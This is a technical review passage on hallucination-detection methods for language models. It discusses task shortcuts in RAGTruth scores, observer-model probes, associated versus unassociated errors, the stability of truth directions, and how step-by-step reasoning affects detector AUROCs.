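RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising news and writing a text from a structured record (data-to-text). Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, noticed that hallucinations are far more common in data-to-text. Their published scores imply these counts for the test responses from Llama-2-7B:

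| Task | Responses | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 150 | 123 |
| Question answering | 150 | 52 |
| Summaries | 150 | 51 |

A rule that flags every data-to-text response, without reading it, catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct ones. Its AUROC is

½ (1 + 123/226 − 27/224) = 0.712.

On the same benchmark, the SAPLMA probe had a reported AUROC of 0.704. ReDeEP, a detector that compares a response's reliance on the supplied text with its reliance on stored knowledge, had 0.733. A detector could easily learn the shortcut, because data-to-text prompts contain JSON records. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer recognised these prompts perfectly.

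The shortcut is useless within a single task, and the AUROCs there are much lower.

| Detector | All tasks | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.682 | 0.523 | 0.641 |
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 |

Hidden states still carried some information about hallucination within each task, and logistic regression extracted it about as well as the more complex detectors. But when Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, the AUROCs were 0.516 for ReDeEP, 0.552 for SAPLMA and 0.514 for logistic regression. Logistic regression also scored only 0.45 to 0.56 when they trained it on one RAGTruth task and tested it on another.

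Some of these transfer results may understate the detectors' performance, because the researchers appear to have computed several AUROCs from yes-or-no predictions instead of continuous scores. A classifier using sparse-autoencoder features flagged every response in five of the six tests between tasks, and its AUROC was exactly 0.5 in all five. Suppose a probe scores two correct answers 0.6 and 0.7 and two hallucinated answers 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags all four, and an AUROC computed from those predictions is 0.5. An AUROC computed from the scores is 1, because both hallucinated answers score higher than both correct ones.

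Logistic regression's AUROC on question answering also equals its average recall over the two classes, as it would for yes-or-no predictions. Its low transfer results could therefore come from a badly placed threshold. SAPLMA also transferred poorly, but this explanation does not seem to apply to it, because it had an AUROC of 0.439 in one test where it flagged every hallucinated response.

### Probes that read another model's text

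Later experiments with a different design had more success. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, gave an observer model the source text, the question and another model's response. They averaged the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the response tokens, reduced the average to 512 principal components and trained a logistic regression on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses. On 2,700 test responses, the AUROC was 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

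The task shortcut explains only a small part of this result. Across four observers, the AUROC was 0.86 to 0.88 within data-to-text, 0.86 to 0.87 within question answering and 0.77 to 0.84 within summaries. Response length also explains little of the result, since comparing only responses of similar length lowered the largest observer's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881.

The probe also worked on responses from models absent from its training data. RAGTruth has responses from six models to each prompt, so Rathmayr and colleagues removed one model's responses from training, along with every prompt used for testing. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.003 on average. But the new responses came from the same tasks, and annotators had labelled them by the same rules.

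Probes trained on RAGTruth transferred less evenly to HaluEval. Without further training, they scored 0.84 to 0.94 on its questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. The result on questions is encouraging, but HaluEval's hallucinated answers have surface features that even first-layer attention can detect. The probes could not have learned quirks specific to HaluEval, although they could have learned a cue that both datasets share, such as word overlap with the source.

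These results differ from those of Dubanowska and colleagues mainly because new generators are an easier test than new datasets. Training data also matters. Rathmayr and colleagues trained other probes on at least 100,000 question–answer pairs without source texts, and these probes scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth. The layer and numerical precision also differed, so the missing source texts may not fully explain the lower scores.

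Research on truth directions suggests why such a mismatch could matter. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that adding context changes the direction between true and false statements, most strongly in the early layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. They also found that even a simple instruction to judge correctness changed the geometry of these directions and how well probes transferred.

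The observer experiments also tested whether the signal requires a low-dimensional subspace. With default regularisation, keeping all dimensions lowered the AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.85. But with stronger regularisation, the full hidden states scored 0.886 to 0.900, slightly better than 512 components. The probe had to be kept from overfitting, which either stronger regularisation or discarding low-variance directions could do.

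In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact token where a hallucination begins. They contrast this with Han and colleagues' probes for long texts, which give each claim a single factuality score. Tokens that start a hallucination are rare, so they measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve. Random scores would give 0.005, the share of such tokens. A classifier on the hidden states of SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) reached 0.242 when SmolLM2 read text by Mistral-7B. The same type of classifier on Mistral's own hidden states reached 0.221.

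This difference is small and comes from one training run with only 57 start tokens, and two of the five classifier types did better with Mistral's own states. Still, it suggests that a detector may not need access to signs of uncertainty inside the model that wrote the text. An observer model has only the text and what it learned in training, so its hidden states may reveal that a claim is unsupported or implausible even if the writing model was highly confident in it.

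### Two kinds of hallucination

A model can give a false answer with high confidence because it has learned a strong but misleading association. It may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city that often appears near his name. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call this an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination has no such link to the subject, as when a model names a city for a person it has learned nothing about.

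They asked LLaMA-3-8B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of real people. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change exceeded the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. This gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

Hidden states at the last token of the prompt were arranged similarly for correct answers and associated errors. At layer 25, the average cosine similarity was about 0.2 within each of these two groups. It was about 0.5 within unassociated errors, because these states received little information about the person and kept more of what the prompts had in common. A cluster separation score, where 0 means overlap and 1 means clear separation, was 0.40 between unassociated errors and correct answers and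 0.002 between associated errors and correct answers.

The AUROCs for detecting each kind of error follow the same pattern.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
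| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Popularity here means monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, so a detector can score 0.87 on unassociated errors just by recognising obscure people. The failure on associated errors may also not show in an overall AUROC. Only 16% of the errors in this dataset are associated, so token probability would have an overall AUROC of about 0.80 even though it detects associated errors no better than chance.

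The sorting rule exaggerates the contrast between the two kinds of error. It classes errors as associated if they depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, and as unassociated if they depend on it less. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the difference in attention unsurprising, and they treat their tests on subject tokens and the last token as independent evidence. But the last token gets its information about the subject through the same attention, so the last-token test is not fully independent.

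Their fine-tuning experiment is also evidence of the overlap. After being trained to refuse questions that lead to unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28% of questions that lead to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so what it had learned did not separate these last two groups.

### Why rank should miss associated errors

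When a model makes an associated error, it concentrates its probability on a few names, as it does when it answers correctly. A spectral score computed from sampled answers should therefore be about equally low in both cases. If the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.95 both for where Obama studied and for where he was born, ten sampled answers to either question will all agree about 60% of the time.

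For a token matrix, the prediction depends on how the model handles contrary evidence. D-Score assumes that a false claim adds a conflict component to the hidden states. If the model recalls an associated error the same way it recalls a fact, nothing obvious would produce that component. This is an inference, because Cheang and colleagues did not compute D-Score or any other spectral score.

Their cosines also show that hidden states need not be more spread out when a model hallucinates more. If every pair of hidden states in a large group has a cosine of 0.2, the uncentred dataset matrix has a stable rank of about 5, and with a cosine of 0.5 it is about 2. The unassociated errors would then have a lower rank than the correct answers, whereas Sharma and colleagues found a higher effective rank for hallucinated answers. The two studies used different tokens, one from the end of the prompt,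 before any answer existed, and the other from the answer itself.

A spectral score that reliably separated associated errors from correct answers about equally popular people would count against the prediction. Researchers would have to fix the layer and the expected direction of the effect in advance and control for answer length. The AUROC of 0.62 for agreement between samples is already some evidence against the strictest version of the prediction, because it suggests that associated errors vary slightly more than facts.

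There is stronger evidence against the broader claim that hidden states do not reflect truth. In Cho and colleagues' tests on popular misconceptions from TruthfulQA, distances to the group averages separated correct from incorrect supplied answers far better than the hidden score did. Confident errors may therefore shift the mean hidden state even when a rank statistic does not detect them.

### Changing the definition of truth

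In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how much a probe's judgement of true statements depends on the other statements labelled true. They used 21 models and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Besides true and false statements, they included fictional ones, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and synthetic ones about invented places and things.

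The researchers trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all others, then retrained it with some fictional or synthetic statements labelled true. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that the first probe accepted and the second rejected. The median rate across models stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. An earlier version of the study, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), used 16 models and also found that unfamiliar statements moved the probe's boundary most.

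The models' own answers changed far more. Dies and colleagues placed 100 fictional or synthetic statements before a true one and asked the models whether that last statement was true, false or neither. The table gives the median share of true statements that the models had previously accepted but no longer called true. The first synthetic set imitates the letter patterns of the true and false statements, and the second imitates those of the fictional ones.

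| Statements placed first | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, first set | 51% | 49% |
| Synthetic, second set | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, true within the story | 17% | 29% |

This does not show that a model's internal representation of truth stays fixed while its answers change. Retraining the probe changes only the labels, whereas the added statements also change the hidden states. A linear probe with thousands of weights may also be able to classify the relabelled statements as true without misclassifying many true ones. A closer comparison would apply the original probe to hidden states recorded after the 100 added statements.

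### Step-by-step reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can make wrong answers look more confident. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, compared eight detectors with and without this reasoning. They used four models, four datasets, three reasoning prompts and two ways of labelling answers, for a total of 768 comparisons. The AUROC was lower with reasoning in 440 of them, or 57%.

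EigenScore's AUROC fell in 48 of its 96 comparisons. The table also gives average AUROCs over the four models and four datasets, both without reasoning and with the simplest prompt, an instruction to think step by step. SelfCheckGPT-Prompt uses a model to judge whether other sampled answers support the response.

| Detector | Falls out of 96 | Labels from matching words | Labels from matching meaning |
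|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 48 | 0.626 → 0.629 | 0.632 → 0.619 |
| Hidden score | 53 | 0.584 → 0.574 | 0.588 → 0.595 |
| Perplexity | 64 | 0.649 → 0.620 | 0.646 → 0.648 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | 68 | 0.676 → 0.637 | 0.562 → 0.544 |

On average, reasoning barely changed the two spectral scores' performance, but individual results changed a lot. With labels based on meaning, EigenScore's AUROC fell from 0.753 to 0.675 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA but rose from 0.658 to 0.802 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure subjects. As with EigenScore in *OpenHalDet*, no AUROC for an individual model and dataset is below 0.5, although some are as low as 0.5001. If the researchers chose each score's direction after seeing the results, that choice would hide any case where reasoning reversed the direction.

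Cheng and colleagues say the falls occur because reasoning makes the model more confident in wrong answers. In one example, a model named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. With a reasoning prompt, it cited "reliable sources", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Three of the 15 answers sampled for EigenScore gave the correct film, so the samples still disagreed somewhat.

Detectors may also do worse because reasoning changes which answers are wrong. Step-by-step prompting raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on PopQA from 49% to 65%, with answers judged by meaning. If reasoning mostly corrects answers the model was unsure of, the remaining errors are those it is confident in, and any detector based on uncertainty will do worse. Comparing only questions that the model gets wrong both with and without reasoning would separate this effect from a loss of cues.

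One of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was trained to reason before answering. Cheng and colleagues also tested it without reasoning by forcing it to leave its reasoning section empty. When labels came from matching words, EigenScore averaged 0.565 without reasoning and 0.539 with it. When labels came from matching meaning, the averages were 0.585 without reasoning and 0.579 with it. The model is small and dates from 2025, so these results may not carry over to the much stronger reasoning models of 2026.
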